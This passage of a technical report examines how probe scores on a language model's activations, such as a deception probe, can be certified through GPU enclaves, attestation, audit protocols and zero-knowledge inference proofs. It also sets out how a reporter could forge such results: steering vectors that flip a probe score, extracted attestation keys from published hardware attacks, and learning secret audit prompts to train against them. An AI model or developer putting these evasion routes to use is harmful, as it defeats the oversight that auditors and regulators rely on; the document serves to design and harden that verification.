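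The percentages understate the slowdown a reporter would face, because both sides of the comparison run in eager mode, without CUDA Graphs. Switching off CUDA Graphs made the unnamed model 3.6 times slower before any encryption. The confidential configuration with hooks took 2.168 seconds, 4.9 times as long as the fastest ordinary configuration (0.445 seconds). Most of that slowdown comes from the way vllm-lens works and would also occur on an ordinary machine.

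Most of this should be avoidable. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest running only the hooked layers in eager mode and replaying the rest. A program that issues probe certificates could go further, because it always does the same thing with the activations. A linear probe is one more multiplication on the GPU, and the program could record it along with the model's own operations. Only the logit would then have to cross the link. This would give up the flexibility of hooks, which researchers want but a certificate program doesn't need.

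Eager mode also matters less when the probe reads a fixed prompt, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass but generates its answer one token at a time. At 1,000 launches per pass and the B300 timings above, confidential mode adds about 19 milliseconds to each pass. That delay is minor for a long prompt that takes the GPUs a second to process, but serious when the model generates 500 tokens, because it recurs for each token and adds about 9.5 seconds in total.

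The test showed that unmodified research tools can read the activations of a very large model in confidential mode, but it produced only timings, with no signed probe scores. It also ran on Hopper GPUs, whose NVLink traffic is unencrypted, so anyone able to tamper with that connection could have changed the activations before the hook copied them.

### Why published overheads differ so much

The measured overhead of confidential mode without any hooks varies widely. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found an overhead below 7 per cent for most queries. In paired runs on one physical machine with B200s, Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that confidential mode reduced throughput by a low single-digit percentage when the software was configured correctly. Verma and Drean measured increases in the time per token of about 1 per cent to over 100 per cent.

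Much of the spread comes from the inference software. After each token, the GPU sends a short message so that the main processor can prepare the next step. In ordinary mode the main processor keeps working while it waits for the message, but in confidential mode vLLM can get stuck waiting. The hosting company Phala found that one of vLLM's default settings saves about 3 milliseconds per token in ordinary mode but adds about 4 in confidential mode. The figures near 1 per cent come from two other inference servers, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang, which include changes by NVIDIA that move the wait to a separate thread.

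The overhead also depends on the workload. For Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with vLLM, Verma and Drean measured an overhead of 118 per cent for one short request and 49 per cent for 32 long ones, because a fixed delay is a smaller share of a longer step. Most of their inference figures come from a single run per setting, so small differences mean little. But Tinfoil sells confidential hosting and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the overhead. The figures are also higher than the 5 to 7 per cent for production use that the company gave in its earlier post on the GLM-5.1 test.

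Probing suits confidential hardware because nobody is waiting for an individual answer, so a reporter with 10,000 prompts to score can send them in large batches. The attestation and encryption software around the model adds little time. *OpenPcc* (2026) measured this overhead separately on an H100 running Llama-3 8B and found that it added a single-digit percentage to the GPU's forward-pass time.

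### Publishing an audit result without sharing the model

Speed is only part of what a certificate needs. *Attestable Audits* is the most complete protocol for getting a trustworthy test result out of an enclave when the developer won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the test. It begins once an auditor and a regulator have agreed on the test code and dataset:

1. An enclave starts from a published image, generates a key pair, and obtains a quote that covers the public key.
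2. The developer and the auditor each check the quote. They use the public key to encrypt what they send, so that only the enclave can read it.
3. The developer uploads the weights, and the auditor uploads the test code and the questions.
4. The enclave hashes everything it has received and runs the test code on the model in a sandbox.
5. The test code returns one combined result, such as an accuracy. The enclave issues an attestation that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes it in a transparency log.
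6. Later, an enclave that serves customers fetches that attestation and includes it in its own quote. It loads the developer's model and stops if the hash is not the audited one.
7. A customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer, the audit result, and an attestation linking them to each other and to the model.

If the model is too large for the auditing enclave, the developer can first have another enclave quantize it and attest that the smaller version came from the original. The audit then tests the smaller version, and *Attestable Audits* treats the result as an approximation for the original.

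The last two steps provide evidence that customers are using the checkpoint the auditor tested, which a probe certificate alone does not. A probe would fit into step 4, where the test code would read activations and return the share of prompts that scored above the threshold. The published version tests only the model's text, and it lacks the replay protection and key rotation that a real deployment would need.

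The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rounded to four bits per weight, in an Amazon Nitro enclave without a GPU. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. For comparison, the same rounded model ran on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version ran on an NVIDIA L40S:

| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary, 4 cores | Ordinary, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
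| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave costs $5.80, about 48 times as much as the GPU at $0.12. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for the ordinary four-core machine, which costs $2.61. At 1.84 tokens per second, the enclave would take 15 hours to produce 100,000 tokens, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU.

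Very little of this is due to the enclave. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10 per cent slower than the ordinary machine. It cost more than twice as much because the host also needs cores, which requires a bigger machine. The rest comes from running a language model without a GPU. *Attestable Audits* predicted that a version on confidential GPUs would have an overhead of about five times and be limited to models that fit on one GPU. The tests on eight H200s and eight B300s have since made both predictions out of date.

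The differences in accuracy between the first three columns are noise, since the model is identical and picks its words partly at random. The gap between those columns and the GPU result is probably real, and comes from the rounding and a different limit on text length. So the enclave measured its model fairly enough, but that model was worse than the one a developer would sell. A probe score from a heavily rounded model would have the same problem.

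### Hiding prompts and weights from each other

*Attestable Audits* tested its protocol on an open model with public benchmarks, so neither side had anything to keep secret. The same was true of an earlier trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with UK AISI and Anthropic. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the model was GPT-2, released years earlier, and the questions came from a public biology dataset. The evaluation took under two hours. The trial tested whether a government body and a company could each approve or refuse every computation, and they could.

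On 27 August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are proprietary. AVERI brought prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from a reserve set that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

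*Double Blind Evals* describes a procedure in which one side rents a confidential machine, in this case with a single H100 on Google's cloud, and starts it with OpenMined's PySyft software. That side can switch the machine off but has no other privileges over it. Each side requests an attestation quote from the machine and checks it. If they need to make their programs work together, they can first exchange mock versions of the model or the benchmark. Each side then uploads its code and secrets over an encrypted connection and reviews the other's code. The machine runs nothing until both sides approve, and it releases the result to whichever side or sides they agreed on.

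The code may itself be secret, which makes it awkward to review. Trask and colleagues reason that any program can be broken down into operations too elementary to be secret. A developer can hide parts of its code as long as those parts call only operations on an agreed list, none of which can send data anywhere. A tool called syft-restrict checks this inside the enclave and attests to the result. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't leak the prompts, without knowing what the code does.

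This works for secrecy but would not be enough for a probe certificate. Trask and colleagues give the addition of two tensors as an example of a harmless operation, but applying a steering vector is also an addition of two tensors, and in the toy example it changed the score from 0.65 to 0.20. Hidden code that uses only permitted arithmetic can falsify any score, so somebody has to be able to inspect the part of the program between the weights and the probe, or that part has to come with a proof about what it computes.

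The pilot did not fully apply the list, because removing all the proprietary operations from Gemini's software would have taken too much engineering. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders can't reproduce builds of Google's system image, because the build process takes private signing keys as inputs. However, the source code is open, and outside experts have validated the build pipeline.

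These limits, together with Google's role in verifying the attestation, affect AVERI more than Google. Google had good reason to believe that its weights were safe, since it knew the cloud, the image and the inference code. AVERI had to rely on Google for all three while protecting its prompts from Google. The setup still protects the prompts better than Google's ordinary service does. A verifier of a probe certificate would be in AVERI's position with more at stake, because it would rely on the reporter for the truth of the score as well as for secrecy.

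*Double Blind Evals* reports no scores or timings. It cites a 2023 NVIDIA article for its claim that the system runs with less than 5 per cent overhead. Trask and colleagues regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck now, ahead of computing costs. This is plausible for a small model on one GPU.

They also speculate that enclaves could help test models with strong hacking skills, because a model that altered its own weights or test software would change the hash, which would halt the machine. Ordinary attestation would not detect the change, because the hardware measures software only as it loads, so the next quote would still look correct.

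### Joining the parts

Different projects have demonstrated most of the parts of a probe certificate separately:

| Part | Demonstrated by | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations from a very large model in confidential mode | Pour Demain, on Tinfoil's platform | A probe score signed in the enclave |
| Binding a test result to hashes of the model and the test | *Attestable Audits* | A GPU, and any use of activations |
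| Keeping proprietary weights and secret prompts from each other | Trask and colleagues | Full inspection of the code, and any use of activations |
| Signing records with an enclave-held key on a GPU server | KNOX; Duddu and He | A probe, a layer and a token position in the record |
| Signing probe readings | jade-codes | An enclave to keep the key from the reporter |

None of these systems combines all the parts. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes the closest design, which combines enclaves, a standard interface through which evaluators can request measurements of a model's internals, and controls on what information may leave. The paper describes the confidential hardware as ready for production but says the interface still needs to be built and tested. The design is mainly meant to give evaluators access without exposing trade secrets. To produce probe certificates,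 it would also have to sign each score together with the checkpoint, the probe and the input.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds the same gap across the field between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place. For probe certificates, the remaining work looks like ordinary engineering, plus the kind of negotiations that slowed the Gemini pilot. The people involved already overlap. Since September 2026, Alejandro Tlaie Boria, who ran the GLM-5.1 test at Pour Demain, has led the work on AI audits at OpenMined, whose software ran the double-blind evaluations.

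## When the hardware can be compromised

Every check on a probe certificate depends on a signature that only a genuine chip should be able to make. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly extracted signing keys from such chips or broken into the enclaves the chips protect, in one case with equipment costing less than 50 euros. Most of these attacks require physical access to the machine, which a reporter with its own servers already has.

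### The reporter as the attacker

Cloud enclaves protect a tenant from the machine's operator, but mainly against software attacks. Chip vendors leave physical security to the data centre. But Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in *TEE.fail* that many applications use enclaves precisely to avoid trusting the operator.

This gap is tolerable in an ordinary cloud. A cloud company has little to gain from one tenant's secrets and would lose customers if it stole them, and its guards and cameras also protect tenants from rogue employees. With a probe certificate, the operator may be the reporter, who gains directly from a false score. In that case, the reporter can open its own servers, practise on spare ones and take as long as it likes, and it employs any guards on the site. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the TEE.fail attack also requires control of the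 operating system's kernel. That would hinder an intruder in a data centre, but a reporter already controls the kernel on its own machines.

Intel originally designed SGX to guard against an attacker much like the reporter. According to the essay *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), its main purpose was to protect films and their decryption keys from the owner of a desktop PC. An owner who defeated it gained one key or one film. Chuang and colleagues explain that the server version gave up some memory protection to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A probe certificate therefore has to be secure against the machine's owner, on hardware that protects against that owner less well than the desktop version did.

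### What an extracted attestation key allows

If an attacker reads an auditor's secret prompts out of an enclave, the damage is limited to those prompts. Stealing an attestation key, which signs a chip's quotes, is far more dangerous because the attacker can then sign quotes for programs that never ran.

Suppose a reporter has extracted such a key and wants to report 0.20 for the toy probe instead of 0.65. They can use a laptop to write a quote containing the expected measurement and the hash of the laptop's own public key. The comparison with the report data, which exposed the laptop's key in the earlier example of a forged record, now passes even though no enclave started and no model ran. A fresh nonce doesn't help, because the reporter can sign a new quote for every nonce. The researchers behind the WireTap attack told The Hacker News (2025) that a stolen key "allows any hacker to masquerade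 as genuine SGX hardware".

The verifier can refuse an enclave-held key after the audit, which makes a stolen copy useless, but a stolen attestation key works for as long as verifiers accept the chip. A verifier who accepts any up-to-date TDX machine will accept quotes from one that the reporter bought second-hand and took apart.

The vendor's own keys are even more powerful. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify chip keys could produce valid quotes for any measurement without having a chip. This matters mainly if a government can pressure the vendor, or if the vendor is also the reporter, as NVIDIA could be, since it publishes its own language models.

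### Attacks published from 2024 to 2026

| Attack | Platform | Access and budget | What the researchers obtained | Physical attacks in the vendor's scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Physical access, under $1,000 | An attestation key | No |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Limited physical access, under €50 | The ability to read and change protected memory | No |
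| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access and control of the operating system, under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and a signing key from inside an AMD virtual machine | No |
| StackWarp, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP, from Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors | Control of the hypervisor | The ability to interfere with a running virtual machine | Not a physical attack |
| TDXRay, 2026 | Intel TDX | Software on the same machine | Users' prompts to a language model, word for word | Not a physical attack |

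The figures for WireTap come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers led the work on that attack. SecurityWeek reported that members of the same team had already broken AMD's protections in 2024 with BadRAM, an attack that used $10 of equipment. StackWarp and TDXRay appear in the timeline of *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth*.

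TEE.fail weakened the case for probe certificates the most. Earlier work had put the cost of the necessary equipment at around $170,000, and some enclave projects, including Secret Network, had argued that such attacks were practical only in a well-funded laboratory. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from a Secret Network enclave and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validators share, without needing an attestation key. Better protection for Intel's signing software would therefore not be enough, because a reporter could attack the enclave-held key directly.

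The result on AMD hardware has the same implication. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from ordinary cryptographic software running in a confidential virtual machine. *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* says that the attack also extracted AMD's attestation keys, but in their own summary, Chuang and colleagues claim to have extracted attestation keys only from Intel hardware.

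TEE.fail also defeated GPU attestation without breaking into a GPU. The team used a forged TDX quote to present the attestation report of an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own, and ran their workload with no protection. Requiring the measured program to fetch the GPU's report itself doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can forge a quote for that program when it isn't running. Flaws in the GPU are harder for outsiders to assess. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that parts of NVIDIA's design are embedded in the chip or available only as compiled programs, and that the design's complexity makes its guarantees hard to reason about.

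Attacks that only read memory, such as TDXRay, cannot change a probe score by themselves. But a dishonest developer could use them to learn an auditor's secret prompts and train the model to do well on those prompts.

The vendors do not dispute the physical attacks. Intel says its server memory encryption was never meant to stop them, and it does not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. Intel's announcement on the third attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), maintains that position and lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected. AMD plans no mitigations either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It also planned none for an attack reported by a group that included several of the Battering RAM researchers, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

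This position is defensible for chips sold to guarded data centres. Intel advises those who rely on a machine to find out how well it is physically protected. But a probe certificate's first premise is that its attestation quote comes from uncompromised hardware, and even the manufacturer doesn't vouch for that when the reporter has the machine.

### Firmware floors and revocation

Requiring a minimum firmware version protects the verifier only against flaws that the vendor can fix. In August 2024, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies claimed to have extracted the root keys of SGX. Intel (2024) replied that the researchers had physical access to the machines, which lacked current updates and were not configured as Intel recommends. This offers cloud customers some reassurance, but a reporter could create the same conditions.

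The floor doesn't stop TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from Intel machines with the fully trusted status "UpToDate", and Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption. According to *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth*, a researcher also extracted an SGX root key from Intel's Gemini Lake processors in March 2026, and Intel cannot replace the key because it is fused into the hardware.

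Vendors can also revoke the certificate of an individual chip, but a reporter who extracted the chip's key to forge scores would not tell the vendor. A vendor could instead revoke a whole generation of processors, but this would shut down every honest service that relies on them. A vendor that considers the attack out of scope has little reason to do so. Vendors can be slow to act even on flaws they acknowledge. In 2022, researchers found vulnerable SGX machines that still counted as trusted months after disclosure.

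Revocation also casts doubt on the chip's old certificates. If a certificate covers fixed prompts, the reporter can replace it by running the same checkpoint again on uncompromised hardware, so an audit agreement should require the developer to keep every certified checkpoint. If the model wrote the text itself, a new run can confirm how the probe scores that text but not that the model wrote it.

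### Third-party hosts and guarded sites

The most direct defence is to put the machine somewhere the reporter cannot touch it. If a cloud company or an auditor hosted it, the reporter would need the host's help or a break-in to tamper with it. The host has to be independent, which rules out a cloud company that owns a large share of the developer.

The verifier also has to know that the quote came from one of the host's chips. Otherwise the reporter could rent a hosted machine for show and forge the quotes at home. The vendor's certificate for an attestation key belongs to a particular machine, so the host can publish a list of its machines' certificates and the verifier can reject all others. This rules out even a genuine key from a second-hand server. Intel suggests that owners identify their machines this way, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting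 such lists. The list should also include GPUs, because TEE.fail used a report from a genuine GPU located elsewhere.

Hosting transfers the physical risk to the developer, whose weights are now in someone else's building. A 2024 attack called HyperTheft showed that model weights can be extracted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND that requires protection against physical attacks in enclaves holding the most sensitive models, but current server enclaves don't offer this protection.

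A developer who won't let the weights leave its premises could allow the verifier to guard a machine there. The most detailed proposal is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for agreements between rival states. It requires continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, and random inspections of critical components. The guards could come from diverse backgrounds.

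Occasional visits wouldn't be enough, because Schneier describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, and a reporter needs to extract only one key. Supervision must also begin before the machine arrives, since a key extracted in a warehouse still works after guards start watching the machine. The verifier would have to buy the server or supervise it from the factory onward.

Cankaya wants monitoring to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. This is ambitious for an entire data centre, but a probe audit is much smaller. The GLM-5.1 test used eight GPUs, so auditing a similar model might need only one locked cage for a few weeks.

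### Evidence of where the machine is

If nobody can guard the machine, an enclave might at least offer evidence of its location. Servers in known places can send it a question and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives after t seconds, the distance to the enclave is at most

d = c × t / 2

where c is about 300,000 kilometres per second. An answer within one millisecond puts the enclave no more than 150 kilometres away, and measurements from several places narrow the area. The enclave can delay its answers to seem further away but can't make itself seem closer.

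Response timing may be enough to establish which country the hardware is in, but not to tell a guarded data centre from a warehouse across the road. It also fails if the attestation key is stolen, because it shows only that whoever answered was nearby. A reporter could put an ordinary computer near the guarded site and have it answer with the stolen key. A host's list of its own chips is more useful evidence, although it depends on the host's honesty.

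Sealed computation goes a step further and ties a result to one machine. It works roughly as follows:

1. The verifier encrypts the input so that the inference software can't read it without a key held by a small trusted program in the same enclave.
2. The trusted program cuts the software off from the network and then releases the key.
3. The software computes its output and gives the trusted program a hash of it.
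4. The trusted program reconnects the software and signs a statement of the time, the place, the available chips and the hash.

The software couldn't read the input before the seal closed, and it committed to an output before the seal opened, so no other computer can have helped produce that output. This method is useful when the inference code is secret, because the verifier needs to inspect only the trusted program. But the software could return a number without running the model, so the verifier still needs evidence about the checkpoint and the probe. A reporter with an attestation key could also forge the trusted program's statement, along with everything else.

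### Certificates from two vendors' hardware

A verifier could require the same result from two machines, one with an Intel processor and one with an AMD processor, and accept it only if the scores agree. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the reporter has a 10 per cent chance of breaking each platform and that the two chances are independent. The chance of forging a result falls from 10 per cent to

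0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

But both machines also hold the auditor's prompts, and the chance that at least one of them leaks the prompts rises to

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

*Attestable Audits* notes that using several platforms strengthens integrity but weakens secrecy, because breaking any one of them leaks the data. That trade-off is clearly worthwhile for a public benchmark but may not be for secret prompts like AVERI's. An auditor could use both platforms for public prompts and only the better-guarded one for secret prompts. Using both also increases the risk to the developer's weights if other companies host the machines, but not if the developer hosts both.

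The assumption of independence is optimistic. Battering RAM and TEE.fail each worked on both Intel and AMD hardware, so a reporter with both machines in its own building might break the second almost as easily as the first. For a large model, both machines would probably also contain NVIDIA GPUs and share any flaw in them. Using two vendors protects most against a flaw in one company's design or the theft of one company's root key, and less against pressure from a government, since Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. Gloria Z considers it probably unacceptable for a treaty to depend only on vendors from one country.

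### Random re-checks

A verifier can also repeat some results on a machine that the reporter doesn't control, or check them by a method that needs no trusted hardware. The reporter must first publish all the certificates and must not know which ones the verifier will choose. If a fraction f of them is false and the verifier re-checks k at random from a large set, the probability of finding at least one false certificate is about

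P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose an evaluation covers 10,000 prompts and the reporter wants to lower the share flagged as deceptive from 5 to 4 per cent. That takes 100 false certificates, so f is 0.01. Re-checking 300 prompts would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing the fraud. But if a decision depends on a single result, and only that result's certificate is false, a sample of 300 would have only a 3 per cent chance of including it. The verifier should therefore always re-check such results.

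Cankaya bases the case for sampling on a "covert adversary", one that wants to cheat only if it can stay hidden. Cheating doesn't pay when

probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

A verifier doesn't need perfect hardware against a company with a reputation to lose. The amounts here are invented, but if a false result were worth $10 million to a developer and exposure would cost it $1 billion, any chance of detection above 1 per cent would be enough to deter it. Sampling also works when the reporter stole the attestation key from a machine that no inspector saw, because sampling tests the score itself.

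The deterrent weakens if the reporter can blame every mismatch on a technical fault. A different GPU can change the last digits of a logit, and memory errors can occur. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what ordinary errors look like, and agreeing on how to investigate any others. For probe scores, the two sides could agree on a tolerance in advance. A change in the toy logit from 0.6 to 0.6001 would then pass, while a change to −1.4 would lead to an investigation.

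### Commercial audits and agreements between states

People who consider enclaves good enough for commercial audits usually compare them with current practice, in which a developer just publishes a number. Forging a certificate is harder than that, because it takes equipment, skill and deliberate fraud, probably by several employees, any of whom could later reveal it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote a definition from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, under which an enclave only has to ensure that an attack is not "economically or logically viable". *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* bluntly describes the record of broken hardware, but its author still thinks the technology is valuable today, and cites Signal's use of SGX to hide its users' contacts from Signal itself.

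The equipment needed for these attacks is now too cheap to meet the Consortium's test. The argument for trusting an enclave now depends on the legal and commercial risk of being caught tampering with it, which is substantial for most companies. It also depends on someone being able to catch a company that tampers, so an enclave on the reporter's premises is much more persuasive with re-checks than without.

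States are harder to deter, and they have better laboratories. Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments", and urges researchers to give low priority to chips that both sides would trust. He notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can hide a back door in a chip that is nearly undetectable even under an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, each side relies only on its own computer. The computers sit together in an isolated room, repeat the same calculation and release a result only if their answers match.

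Gloria Z calls key extraction "relatively low-hanging fruit" between states, but she thinks most known hardware weaknesses can be fixed and expects commercial demand for private AI services to pay for much of the work. Her main long-term remedy is open chip designs, which outsiders can inspect. Several projects are producing such designs, and some are already in commercial products. But she admits that manufacturing remains opaque, and that a company has little to gain from making a commercial service robust against extreme adversaries.

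Gloria Z and Cankaya agree that today's enclaves are inadequate for a treaty, but the case for using them in commercial audits doesn't require them to be adequate for one. The hardest cases fall between treaties and ordinary commercial audits. If a regulator's permission to release a valuable model depended on one probe result, a private developer could have almost as strong a motive to cheat as a state. The verifier should then require listed chips in a machine that the developer has never had unsupervised access to.

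## Proving the result without trusted hardware

A verifier who distrusts the reporter's chips can ask for a mathematical proof of the computation, have a second party repeat it, or check a fingerprint of the model's activations. The systems built so far mostly verify which model wrote a text. Each method could also support the claim that a particular probe gave the reported score for a particular checkpoint and input.

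### How a proof replaces the arithmetic

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights. The prover, whoever runs the model, then produces a proof with each result. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the result, without repeating the computation. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

In *Sable*, a proof system for language models, Solberg (2026) commits to the weights with a Merkle tree over an encoded copy twice as long as the original. Changing one weight changes at least half of the encoded values in its part of the tree, so a few random checks will expose a substitution.

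The proof relies on the sumcheck protocol, which checks a long sum without adding it up. The toy probe's dot product shows how it works. Multiplying the activations and the probe weights by ten gives whole numbers, h = (10, 5, 8, 30) and w = (5, −10, 20, 0), with a dot product of 160 (standing for 1.6). Now place the four entries of each list at the corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square. One formula of this form fits each list:

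W(x, y) = 5 + 15x − 15y − 5xy

H(x, y) = 10 − 2x − 5y + 27xy

The prover claims that W × H adds up to 160 over the four corners.

1. The prover adds the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result as a formula in x, which is 220x² − 60x.
2. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 0 and 160, and confirms that they add up to 160. It then picks a random x, say 3, where the formula gives 1,800.
3. The prover sets x = 3 and sends W × H as a formula in y, which is −2,280y² + 3,680y + 200. The verifier confirms that y = 0 and y = 1 give 200 + 1,600 = 1,800. It picks y = 2, where the formula gives −1,560.
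4. The verifier obtains W(3, 2) = −10 and H(3, 2) = 156 from the commitments and confirms that their product is −1,560.

To report a score of 0.20, a reporter would need a total of −40 and would have to send a false formula in step 1. Two different quadratic formulas agree at most at two values of x. Sable draws its random numbers from about 2^124 possibilities, so the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value at the chosen x, and the error carries through to step 4. Doubling the length of the lists adds only one round. The prover can derive the random numbers by hashing its own messages, which lets anyone check the proof later without contacting the prover.

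However, step 4 uses a value calculated from activations that the prover also supplied. The rest of the proof has to show that the committed weights produce those activations from this input.

### Why the forward pass costs more than the probe

Solberg's main test model, Qwen2.5-32B, has 5,120 activations per layer and 32.5 billion weights. A linear probe takes 5,120 multiplications per token, while the forward pass takes roughly 32.5 billion. The model also performs operations other than addition and multiplication, such as rounding and exponentials. The prover verifies these by showing that each input and output appear together in a table of correct pairs. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens contains about 108 billion of these table lookups. The probe's sigmoid needs no lookups, because the verifier can compute it from the logit.

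Certifying a probe's score could take less work than proving that the model generated a given text. If the probe reads layer 20 of 64 on a fixed prompt, the later layers cannot affect the score, so the prover could stop after about a third of the work. If the model wrote the text that the probe reads, the prover needs all 64 layers to also prove that the model wrote it.

### Proving times and proof sizes

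Anthropic released FlashProve, a zero-knowledge prover, on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the test model was a 400-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 4 that uses about 17 billion weights per token. Solberg published Sable the same month.

| | FlashProve | Sable, shorter text | Sable, longer text |
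|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion weights |
| Tokens | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Proving time on one GPU | 59 s, or about 9 s each in a batch of 24 | 92.5 s | 397.5 s |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB | 345.7 MiB |
| Checking time, without a GPU | 17 to 21 s | 18.8 s | 40.2 s |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | No |

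The 59-second figure comes from *Maverick* (2026), which describes a rival method, and the batch figure comes from Solberg. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at about 71 to 93 times prefill, the time an ordinary server needs to process the same prompts. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as his own server needs for the same work, and about 90 times as long as a faster 8-bit server would need.

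These ratios are a large improvement on the overhead of 1,000 times or more that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) gave as typical earlier in 2026. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) proves every token of a reply, but for much smaller models, at about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3.

A slowdown of 70 to 90 times would be too great for a chat service but is manageable for a probe audit. At FlashProve's batch speed, one GPU could generate proofs for 10,000 prompts of 1,024 tokens each in about 26 hours, after spending 39 minutes committing to the weights. A verifier with 24 processor cores, each checking a different proof, could check them all in about two and a half hours.

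The remaining limits are harder to remove by spending more money. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, does not hide the model's architecture, and could leak information about the weights through the time a proof takes. Anthropic also does not promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code all match. Sable hides much less, and anyone who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could calculate all the weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for open models.

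In both systems, the prover also reads the prompts. An auditor with a secret test set would have to show it to the developer, which an enclave avoids.

### The proof is about an integer model

Proof systems work with whole numbers, but language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after almost every operation. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with an integer version and prove what that version computes.

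The integer and floating-point versions of a model behave differently. Sable's integer model picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. For FlashProve, Anthropic compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's most likely tokens. According to Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, none of the replies matched at every position. A single different token is enough to make a reply fail, so this result doesn't mean that the integer model is bad. But a probe score from one version can't be treated as a score for the other, and a probe trained on floating-point activations may be less accurate on integer ones.

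A developer could remove the discrepancy by selling the integer version of the model. Solberg's server generates text as fast as an 8-bit server when handling one request, and 79 per cent as fast when handling 32. Whoever trains the probe would also have to use the integer model's activations.

Song proposes to prove the floating-point run itself. The prover records the run and proves that each step in a random sample falls within a published rounding tolerance. The largest model with a full proof of this kind in Song's summary has only 0.6 billion weights, and its proof took 450 seconds. The default settings are a bigger problem for probes, because they tolerate errors in just under half of the computation. They would catch a provider who runs a cheaper model to save money, but they could miss a steering vector at one layer of 64, which affects less than 2 per cent of the computation and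 can still reverse a probe's result.

### Running the model again

A second party can repeat the forward pass and compare the scores, but the developer has to give it the weights and the verifier has to trust it. Repeating the pass takes about as much computation as the original run. *Maverick* reduces the work by having the server do the large matrix multiplications and the client check them, but it doesn't reduce the disclosure. For Llama 4, the client has to store 28 gigabytes of weights and 11 gigabytes of other data.

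Anchuri and colleagues describe a way to settle a dispute between two servers when the verifier trusts neither, provided that at least one is honest. Each server commits to all its intermediate results, and a referee compares their results at the midpoint of the computation. If they match, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed section until one step remains, then recomputes that step. For a trillion steps, this takes about 40 rounds. The method requires honest servers to get identical results, which floating-point arithmetic does not guarantee.

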